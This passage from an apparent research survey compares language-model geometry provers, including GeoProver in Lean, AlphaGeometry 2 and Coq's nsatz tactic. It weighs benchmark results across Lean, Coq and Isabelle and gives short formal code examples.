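The same formula holds for A₂, and the formulas for the other four points use the midpoints of their own sides. The last step is to show that the three sums on the right are equal. With O as the origin and R as the radius of the circle through the corners, each sum is 2R² + A·B + B·C + C·A.

The plan replaces the large system with six small ones, each in 10 variables, with three quadratic equations and one requirement that an expression be nonzero. Two more systems, with three and two equations in at most 10 variables, show that the sums are equal.

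The proof of the first lemma uses school geometry. O is equally far from B and C, so OMₐ is perpendicular to BC. A₁ is on BC, so the triangle OMₐA₁ has a right angle at Mₐ, and the Pythagorean theorem gives OA₁² = OMₐ² + MₐA₁². MₐA₁ equals HMₐ because A₁ and H are on the same circle centered at Mₐ.

In algebraic form, the right angle also shows what a non-degeneracy condition does. Write d for the vector from B to C, n for the vector from O to Mₐ, and w for the vector from Mₐ to A₁. For two vectors in the plane, let x × y mean x₁y₂ − x₂y₁, which is zero when they are parallel. The hypotheses are n · d = 0 and w × d = 0, the goal is w · n = 0, and the identity

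|d|² (w · n) = (w · d)(n · d) + (n × d)(w × d)

connects them. Here the multipliers, w · d and n × d, are themselves polynomials. The identity proves only that |d|² times the goal is zero. To remove |d|², Lean needs to know that d is not zero, in other words that B and C are different points. If a formal statement leaves such a condition out, the proof gets stuck at this step, and a figure in which the factor is zero is a natural place to look for a counterexample.

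### How much came from algebra and how much from the model

Shen and colleagues tested GeoProver on the 200 statements that MechGeo had written with Claude Opus 4.8, and on 31 plane geometry statements from the Putnam competition, a North American contest for undergraduates. The time limit was two hours per statement. In the first comparison, all the agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Goedel-Prover-V2, which is itself a model, had 32 attempts per statement.

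| Prover | MechGeo's statements (200) | Putnam statements (31) | Proved in total (231) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (8B) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hilbert, an agentic prover | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 43 | 1 | 44 |
| GeoProver | 67 | 6 | 73 |
| GeoProver without computer algebra | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| GeoProver without computer algebra or the `to_poly` tools | 19 | 0 | 19 |

The computer algebra tools increased GeoProver's number of proofs from 19 to 73. Without them, GeoProver did worse than the general-purpose agent Numina-Lean-Agent, so its lead depended on the certificates. The comparison may be slightly unfair to Hilbert, because Shen and colleagues replaced its usual Lean-trained prover model with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

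The experiment did not test planning, because every version of GeoProver used it. The 2008 problem, which GeoProver solved with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, is good evidence that planning reduces the algebra, but it is only one example.

At least 45 of the 231 statements are false, so no prover could have proved them all. In the GPT-5.6 Sol run that Shen and colleagues compared with expert readers, GeoProver refuted those 45 and proved 145 of the 200 non-Putnam statements. On the same model, it also proved 30 of the 31 Putnam statements. Changing only the model raised the total number of proofs from 73 to 175.

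The stronger model thus added 102 proofs, whereas the algebra tools had added 54 to the weaker model's total. Shen and colleagues did not repeat the experiment without algebra tools on GPT-5.6 Sol or run Numina-Lean-Agent on it. A stronger model may need the tools less because it can find more of the identities itself, or it may use the tools better. The published results do not show which is true, so it is unclear how much of the progress on geometry is due to GeoProver's design.

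### The olympiad results

The 2025 models that Song and colleagues tested proved none of the 43 IMO problems in LeanGeo-Bench. MechGeo's test set also contains 43 past IMO problems, probably the same ones. The next table shows the prover's results when it uses GPT-5.6 Sol.

| | Past IMO problems | Lean-IMO-Bench geometry | IMO 2026, Problem 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who wrote the Lean statements | MechGeo | Lean experts | MechGeo |
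| Statements | 43 | 14 | 1 |
| Proved as written | 29 | 12 | 1 |
| Refuted | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Proved after experts repaired them | 14 | 2 | none needed |

GeoProver settled every statement. It proved 29 past IMO statements as written, 28 of them in less than two hours and the other one in two hours and six minutes. Shen and colleagues then read all 29 and judged them faithful to the original problems. Most of the remaining 14 statements lacked a non-degeneracy or order condition.

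The system therefore went from the problem text to a proof of the right theorem, with no human help, for 29 of the 43 problems (67%). It mistranslated the other 14, and the prover proved all of them once people had corrected the statements.

On Lean-IMO-Bench, GeoProver proved five of the six basic statements and seven of the eight advanced ones. The previous best was two, by LEAP. Shen and colleagues give 12 out of 14 as the score to compare with other systems, because the two repaired statements no longer match the benchmark.

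Solutions to all past IMO problems are public, and GPT-5.6 Sol had probably seen many of them in training. It would still have had to turn a remembered solution into a Lean proof, but the cleanest test is Problem 2 of the 2026 olympiad, which took place in the same month as GPT-5.6's release. MechGeo translated the problem without expert repair, and GeoProver wrote a 569-line proof in one round of about 82 minutes.

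Many lines of that proof establish facts that a person would read off the figure. The problem places two points, K and L, inside certain triangles and assumes three pairs of equal angles. GeoProver defines a quantity for three points that is positive if they run counterclockwise, negative if they run clockwise, and zero if they lie on one line. It proves that if X is in the triangle ABC, the quantity for A, B and X never has the opposite sign to the quantity for A, B and C. This turns "inside a triangle" into an inequality between polynomials. A longer lemma shows that the two angles in each given pair turn in the same direction.

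### Geometry solvers outside Lean

Before 2026, computers could solve most IMO geometry problems, but only outside general proof assistants. On the 2024 IMO problems, Google DeepMind used AlphaGeometry 2, which has its own language, for geometry and AlphaProof, which works in Lean, for the other subjects. As Jiang and colleagues note, experts first translated the problems for both systems, which together earned 28 of 42 points.

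*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes this language. The original version had nine basic relations, such as `cong a b c d` for AB = CD. The theorem that an isosceles triangle has equal base angles fits on one line. The hypotheses `triangle a b c` and `a b = a c` come first, followed by a question mark and the goal, which uses `eqangle` to equate the angles at B and C.

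A symbolic engine applies a fixed set of deduction rules to the given facts until it can derive nothing new. If it has not reached the goal, a language model proposes an auxiliary construction, and the engine runs again. In its best configuration of a single search tree, AlphaGeometry 2 kept 128 candidate figures at a time, tried 32 suggestions for each, and added constructions up to four levels deep. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of 50 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024 (84%), compared with 54% for the first AlphaGeometry. Some of the 50 are halves of two-part problems.

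Other systems choose constructions differently. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) uses rules that favor midpoints, reflections, feet of perpendiculars and points where several curves meet. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) trained its language model on 100,000 artificial problems, a thousandth as many as the first AlphaGeometry used, and solved 22 of 30 IMO problems.

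*Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents InternGeometry, which is closer to GeoProver. Its model proposes intermediate claims as well as constructions, reads the engine's response and continues for up to 200 steps. InternGeometry solved 44 of the 50 problems with up to 256 attempts at each. It did significantly worse when Zhao and colleagues allowed it to propose only constructions, which supports GeoProver's emphasis on lemmas. They report that most of the unsolved problems involve computations the engine cannot do.

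Algebra can fill part of that gap. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) revived Wu Wen-tsün's 1970s method for proving geometry theorems with polynomials. The method solved 15 of 30 IMO problems without a language model, nearly all of them on a laptop. The first AlphaGeometry had failed to solve two of the 15, including the second half of the 2008 problem that GeoProver later split into lemmas.

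The solvers outside Lean differ from GeoProver in which problems they can express and what information they take from a drawing. AlphaGeometry 2's language can express 88% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. The rest involve solid geometry, inequalities, nonlinear equations or arbitrarily many points, all of which Lean can express. Song and colleagues add that systems of this type cannot easily use tools from other fields, such as trigonometry.

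AlphaGeometry 2 also draws each figure numerically and uses the drawing to check that two points are distinct or that two triangles have the same orientation. The drawing program penalizes figures in which points come close together. This is sensible for contest problems, whose setters have an ordinary figure in mind, but a solver that avoids collapsed figures can miss that a statement is false for a flat parallelogram. GeoProver has to prove conditions like distinctness and orientation from the hypotheses, which makes its work harder but is also how it finds faulty statements.

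The scores of the two kinds of system are not directly comparable, because the problem sets are not identical and AlphaGeometry 2's 84% counts as failures the problems its language cannot express. In a separate test, Gemini correctly translated 33 of 44 IMO problems into AlphaGeometry's language. MechGeo's rate for Lean statements was similar, at 29 of 43, so translation also remained a weak point outside Lean.

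### Where the evidence stops

MechGeo starts from text and GeoProver starts from a Lean statement, so neither takes a figure as input. The results therefore don't cover school problems that give a length or a right angle only in the drawing. Nobody has tested the system in Coq or Isabelle, and `to_poly` relies on Mathlib's definitions. Most tests stopped after two hours per statement, but in a separate run Shen and colleagues allowed GPT-5.6 Sol up to 24 hours for each IMO problem.

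The choice of model matters most in practice. Users can expect GeoProver to find fewer than half as many proofs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as with GPT-5.6 Sol. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published results on geometry in Lean with the models released since August. Those models may well do better, because AI agents have since completed far larger Lean projects. For example, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) presents a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, about 43.1 million lines long, that dozens of agents wrote in 24 days under human direction.

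## Does it matter whether the target is Lean, Coq or Isabelle?

GeoProver works only in Lean, but in 2025 models proved the most geometry in Coq. On the same 1,056 MATP-BENCH problems, the same six models produced a statement with a working proof almost three times as often in Coq as in Lean. The table shows the averages He and colleagues report for ten attempts per problem.

| Six-model average, pass@10 (%) | Lean 4 | Coq | Isabelle |
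| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Statement and proof** | | | |
| High school | 6.39 | 18.07 | 7.63 |
| University | 2.85 | 7.55 | 4.49 |
| Competition | 1.29 | 3.67 | 0.86 |
| All | 4.26 | 12.15 | 4.65 |
| **Statement only** | | | |
| High school | 40.36 | 29.07 | 36.49 |
| University | 48.52 | 34.56 | 50.34 |
| Competition | 51.27 | 53.50 | 42.58 |
| All | 45.16 | 33.74 | 43.51 |

Coq had the lowest overall score for statements and the highest for proofs. Statement scores were about 11 times proof scores in Lean, 9 times in Isabelle and less than 3 times in Coq. On high-school problems, o1 succeeded end to end 28.37% of the time in Coq and 7.63% in Lean. For statements alone, it succeeded 42.65% of the time in Coq and 53.12% in Lean.

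Some of the Coq and Isabelle figures are unreliable. Llama's competition score in Coq is 0.17%, although solving one of the 116 problems would give 0.86%. Weighting the three levels by their numbers of problems changes the end-to-end averages to 11.8% for Coq and 5.5% for Isabelle, while Lean's stays at 4.3%. Such errors are too small to explain Coq's lead.

He and colleagues credit Coq's more mature tactics, its larger stock of formalized mathematics, and its command-by-command proof style, which may be easier for models to learn. They blame Isabelle's strict proof structure. They ran no experiments to test these explanations.

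### The isosceles triangle in Coq and Isabelle

Here is the theorem about the isosceles triangle in Coq, with points written as pairs of coordinates:

```coq
Require Import Reals Nsatz.
Open Scope R_scope.

Record point := { X : R; Y : R }.

Definition dist2 (P Q : point) :=
  (X P - X Q) * (X P - X Q) + (Y P - Y Q) * (Y P - Y Q).

Theorem isosceles_median (A B C M : point)
  (hAB : dist2 A B = dist2 A C)
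  (hMx : X M - X B = X C - X M)
  (hMy : Y M - Y B = Y C - Y M) :
  (X A - X M) * (X C - X B) + (Y A - Y M) * (Y C - Y B) = 0.
Admitted.
```

`Record` defines a point as two real numbers, and `dist2` is the squared distance between two points. The hypotheses `hMx` and `hMy`, one for each coordinate, make M the midpoint of BC. The conclusion is the dot product from the Lean version, multiplied out. `Admitted` serves the same purpose as Lean's `sorry`.

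In Isabelle, the same theorem can go into a file that imports the HOL-Analysis library:

```isabelle
theorem isosceles_median:
  fixes A B C M :: "real^2"
  assumes "dist A B = dist A C"
    and "M = midpoint B C"
  shows "inner (A - M) (C - B) = 0"
  sorry
```

`real^2` is the type of vectors with two real components. Isabelle treats points and vectors alike here, so an ordinary minus sign is enough, whereas the Lean version needs the special subtraction `-ᵥ`. Isabelle's library, like Lean's, supplies distance, midpoint and dot product. In the Coq version, the writer has to define them or spell them out, and Coq would still compile the file if one of the formulas were wrong.

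Coq also has libraries that do not start from coordinates. GeoCoq develops geometry from Alfred Tarski's axioms, which use only points and two basic relations, one for a point lying between two others and one for two pairs of points being equally far apart. There, the angle AMB is a right angle if A is as far from B as from the mirror image of B in M. In our triangle that mirror image is C, so the hypotheses are already the definition of the conclusion and there is almost nothing left to prove, whereas a proof in coordinates needs a short calculation.

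### Geometry libraries and automation

GeoCoq eventually derives coordinates from the axioms, so users can prove theorems about Tarski's points by algebra. Coq users have also built libraries closer to school geometry. *A Coq-based Library for Interactive and Automated Theorem Proving in Plane Geometry* describes one that postulates points, lines and the relations between them and is meant for teaching. Shen and colleagues list further work in Coq, including versions of two classical methods for proving geometry theorems automatically.

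Isabelle users have ported chapters 2 to 13 of GeoCoq and some additional files, but not the last three chapters, which introduce coordinates. A model can use any of these libraries only if it can supply their names and the checker has them installed.

Coq's most useful tool for problems of this kind is probably `nsatz`, a tactic for polynomial equations. Grégoire, Pottier and Théry (2008) describe the method in *Proof Certificates for Algebra and their Application to Automatic Geometry Theorem Proving*. It looks for multipliers like those in GeoProver's certificates, but it may also multiply the goal by a nonzero constant. GeoProver's language model has to call an algebra program and write the resulting identity into the proof, whereas a Coq user only has to write `nsatz`, and the search runs while Coq checks the file. In the isosceles triangle problem, unfolding `dist2` leaves only polynomial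 equations, and `nsatz` can prove the goal with a constant of 2.

Two design choices made the method practical. The search stops as soon as it can express the goal through the hypotheses, without completing the Gröbner basis. The certificate also lists intermediate polynomials, each built from earlier ones, so Coq does not have to expand one very large identity. In an artificial example with very high powers of one variable, the expanded certificate had 307,720 characters and the stepwise one had 630.

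Grégoire and his colleagues proved Desargues's theorem, Pascal's theorem and 20 others in this way. For a theorem about isosceles triangles, the program found the certificate in about a thousandth of a second. The certificate for Ceva's theorem took 181 seconds to find and 2.5 seconds to check.

But the tactic needs a correct statement. Desargues's theorem, about two triangles whose corresponding corners lie on three lines through one point, fails for some collapsed figures. To find the exceptions, Grégoire and colleagues let the program multiply the goal by a polynomial in some of the coordinates. They factored that polynomial with Maple, a computer algebra system, and translated its seven factors into exceptional cases, such as two sides being parallel. They did this by hand for almost every theorem. They warn that a condition contradicting the other hypotheses would make a theorem true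 but useless.

Lean had no tactic like Coq's `nsatz` in August 2021, when Bailey asked for one on the Lean users' chat (*Nsatz-like tactic*, 2021). The later `polyrith` tactic suggests a line for the user to paste into the proof, so a model that writes the whole file in one go never receives it.

Isabelle's Sledgehammer has the same drawback. It prints a proof for the user to insert, so it is of little use to a model that cannot read its output. Grégoire and colleagues mention that Isabelle also has a Gröbner basis procedure, and they found that HOL Light, a smaller proof assistant, handled some of their theorems faster than Coq did. Coq's `nsatz` still suits one-shot answers particularly well.

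This makes it plausible that Coq's tactics deserve the credit He and colleagues give them. But the tactic handles only equations, and nobody has reported how many of the successful Coq proofs used it. The scores also suggest a cause that has little to do with geometry. The average in Coq was 2.8 times the average in Lean at high-school and competition level, and 2.6 times at university level. A tactic that solves certain kinds of problem should help more at some levels than at others, so a nearly constant factor fits better with something that affects every file, such as how often the code compiles.

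### Did the models prove the right theorems in Coq?

Nobody checked whether the theorems that models proved in the end-to-end task matched the problems, so some of Coq's lead may come from easier theorems. Take the school problem with AB = 5 and BC = 3, where the figure shows B between A and C and the task is to find AC. A model could write:

```coq
Theorem find_AC (AB BC AC : R) :
  AB = 5 -> BC = 3 -> AC = AB + BC -> AC = 8.
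```

This theorem contains no points. It assumes that the lengths add up, which is the only geometric step in the problem, so Coq only has to check a sum. A model may be more likely to make this kind of assumption in Coq, where it has to define the plane itself, than in Lean, where Mathlib provides one.

GPT-4.1's results in Coq give some reason to suspect that the formal theorems were easier than the competition problems. On its first attempt, it solved 7.62% of the competition problems, compared with 6.96% of high-school problems and 2.56% of university problems. Nine further attempts raised its competition score only to 9.48%. In Lean, its first attempts solved no competition problems, and none of the 2025 models in LeanGeo-Bench solved an olympiad problem. It is hard to believe that GPT-4.1 could otherwise have written complete proofs of about ten olympiad theorems in Coq without seeing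 an error message.

Models produced acceptable formal statements of high-school problems less often in Coq than in Lean, but the separate statement scores do not settle the matter. He and colleagues could test the suspicion with little effort by having their GPT-4o judge check the theorems that Coq accepted.

### Compiling in four assistants

Only the end-to-end task requires code that compiles. If models write valid Coq more often than valid Lean, Coq has an advantage on that task, even if its proofs are no easier to find.

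*ITPEval* (Wu, George and Anandkumar, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, provides some evidence that the choice of target matters. Five models were given 100 miniF2F theorems in words and asked to state them formally in Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light. In Rocq, 32.7% of the outputs compiled, compared with 31.3% in HOL Light, 10.8% in Lean and 8.6% in Isabelle. Rocq's rate was about three times Lean's, which is similar to Coq's advantage in MATP-BENCH, and Isabelle was close to Lean in both tests.

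The match may be a coincidence. The models in ITPEval are newer, the problems have no figures, and Wu and colleagues call this part of their study exploratory. Still, compile rates would explain the constant factor across difficulty levels, and so far no other explanation has its own data to support it.

The main part of ITPEval tests translation from one proof assistant to another. It uses 1,560 files containing 6,848 theorems, and each item exists in all four languages. Some files define everything they need, while others are miniF2F statements or come from existing libraries. The models had one attempt and no feedback. When translating a proof, they received the complete proof in the source language.

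The table shows the share of outputs that the target assistant accepted, averaged over the five models. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates for each pair of languages.

| Target | Statement from words (%) | Statement from another assistant (%) | Proof from another assistant (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lean 4 | 10.8 | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Rocq | 32.7 | 16.5 | 4.4 |
| Isabelle | 8.6 | 21.1 | 2.6 |
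| HOL Light | 31.3 | 22.7 | 5.1 |

Isabelle was among the easiest targets for statements translated from another proof assistant, but the hardest for proofs. This gives some support to the idea that its proof format is difficult for models, and Wu and colleagues offer a similar interpretation. But the proof ranking rests on few successes, with about 29 in Isabelle, 34 in Lean and 49 in Rocq out of 1,110 attempts for each. Isabelle was also the hardest target for statements when the models started from words rather than from another assistant.

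Lean and Rocq both rest on dependent type theory, yet translating between them was not consistently easier than translating to or from the other two systems. Whether a proof came from a real library mattered much more than whether the systems had similar logic. GPT-5.5, the best model, translated 29.7% of the proofs in self-contained files but only 5.2% of those from real libraries. Overall, it translated 29.1% of statements and 10.5% of proofs.

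The choice of model could matter more than the choice of proof assistant. GPT-5.5 wrote valid HOL Light statements 80.9% of the time, compared with 25.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and less than 4% for each of the other three models. HOL Light accounted for 946 of GPT-5.5's 1,360 successful statements, and excluding it would lower the model's score from 29.1% to about 12%.

These scores measure whether a statement compiles, not whether it is faithful to the original. Wu and colleagues also tried to prove that Lean translations of miniF2F statements were equivalent to reference versions, and succeeded for 174 of 322 (54.0%). Some of the others may also be correct, because the proof search was limited. Wu and colleagues did not run this check in the other three proof assistants, so it is unknown whether Rocq's higher compile rate came with more unfaithful statements.

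### One intermediate language for several assistants

A program can also translate one intermediate description of a problem into the languages of several proof assistants. In *KELPS*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to turn a problem into "knowledge equations", each stating that two expressions denote the same thing. Fixed rules then convert the equations into Lean, Coq or Isabelle. MechGeo's GeoIR is also an intermediate description, but it has rules only for Lean.

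On miniF2F, 88.9% of the KELPS statements compiled in Lean and 82.2% in Isabelle. For DeepSeek-V3, a general model that wrote the code directly, the figures were 81% and 56.5%. The intermediate language clearly helped in Isabelle, but the KELPS Lean score doesn't test it, because that score came from a version of the model that Zhang and colleagues had trained to write Lean directly. The comparison therefore does not quite support their conclusion that the intermediate language makes performance more consistent across proof assistants. They give no scores for Coq.

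The Isabelle statements that compiled were about as good as the Lean ones. A model judge scored every statement from 0 to 5, with 0 for any that did not compile. Among those that compiled, DeepSeek-V3's statements averaged about 4.9 in both languages. The judge was DeepSeek-V3 itself, which probably raised the scores, but there is no obvious reason this would favor one language. Again, most of the difference between the proof assistants was in how often the statements compiled.

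KELPS has not been tested on geometry problems with figures. Zhang and colleagues removed problems with figures from their data and list geometric reasoning as future work.

DeepSeek-V3's 81% in Lean is also far above the 10.8% that newer models averaged in ITPEval on problems from the same collection. A gap this large must come mostly from the test conditions, such as what the prompt asked for and how the checker was set up. A ranking of proof assistants from any single test may depend as much on those conditions as on the assistants.

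### Where the geometry results are now

The 2025 ranking may no longer hold. The strongest geometry results of 2026 are in Lean, which had the lowest end-to-end average in MATP-BENCH. The 200 problems Shen and colleagues used even include 22 classical theorems from Grégoire and colleagues' Coq work. Most other research on language models and geometry proofs also targets Lean, so Lean's present lead may partly reflect where researchers have put their effort.

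Provers exist for the other assistants, but they have mostly been applied to other subjects. Wu and colleagues mention ProofWala, a 2025 system for Lean and Coq, whose developers study how training on one language helps with the other. In Isabelle, researchers have had a language model write the outline of a proof and left the gaps to automatic tools, which makes better use of Sledgehammer than a one-shot test can. Nobody appears to have tested a comparable system on the problems GeoProver solved.

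Part of GeoProver's method should transfer easily. Grégoire and colleagues point out that another proof assistant can reuse their certificates if it has its own trusted checker, because a polynomial identity is the same in every system. Moving the rest would take more work. For each assistant, someone would have to re-prove the rules that turn its geometric definitions into polynomials, and the language model would have to know its library as well as it now knows Mathlib.
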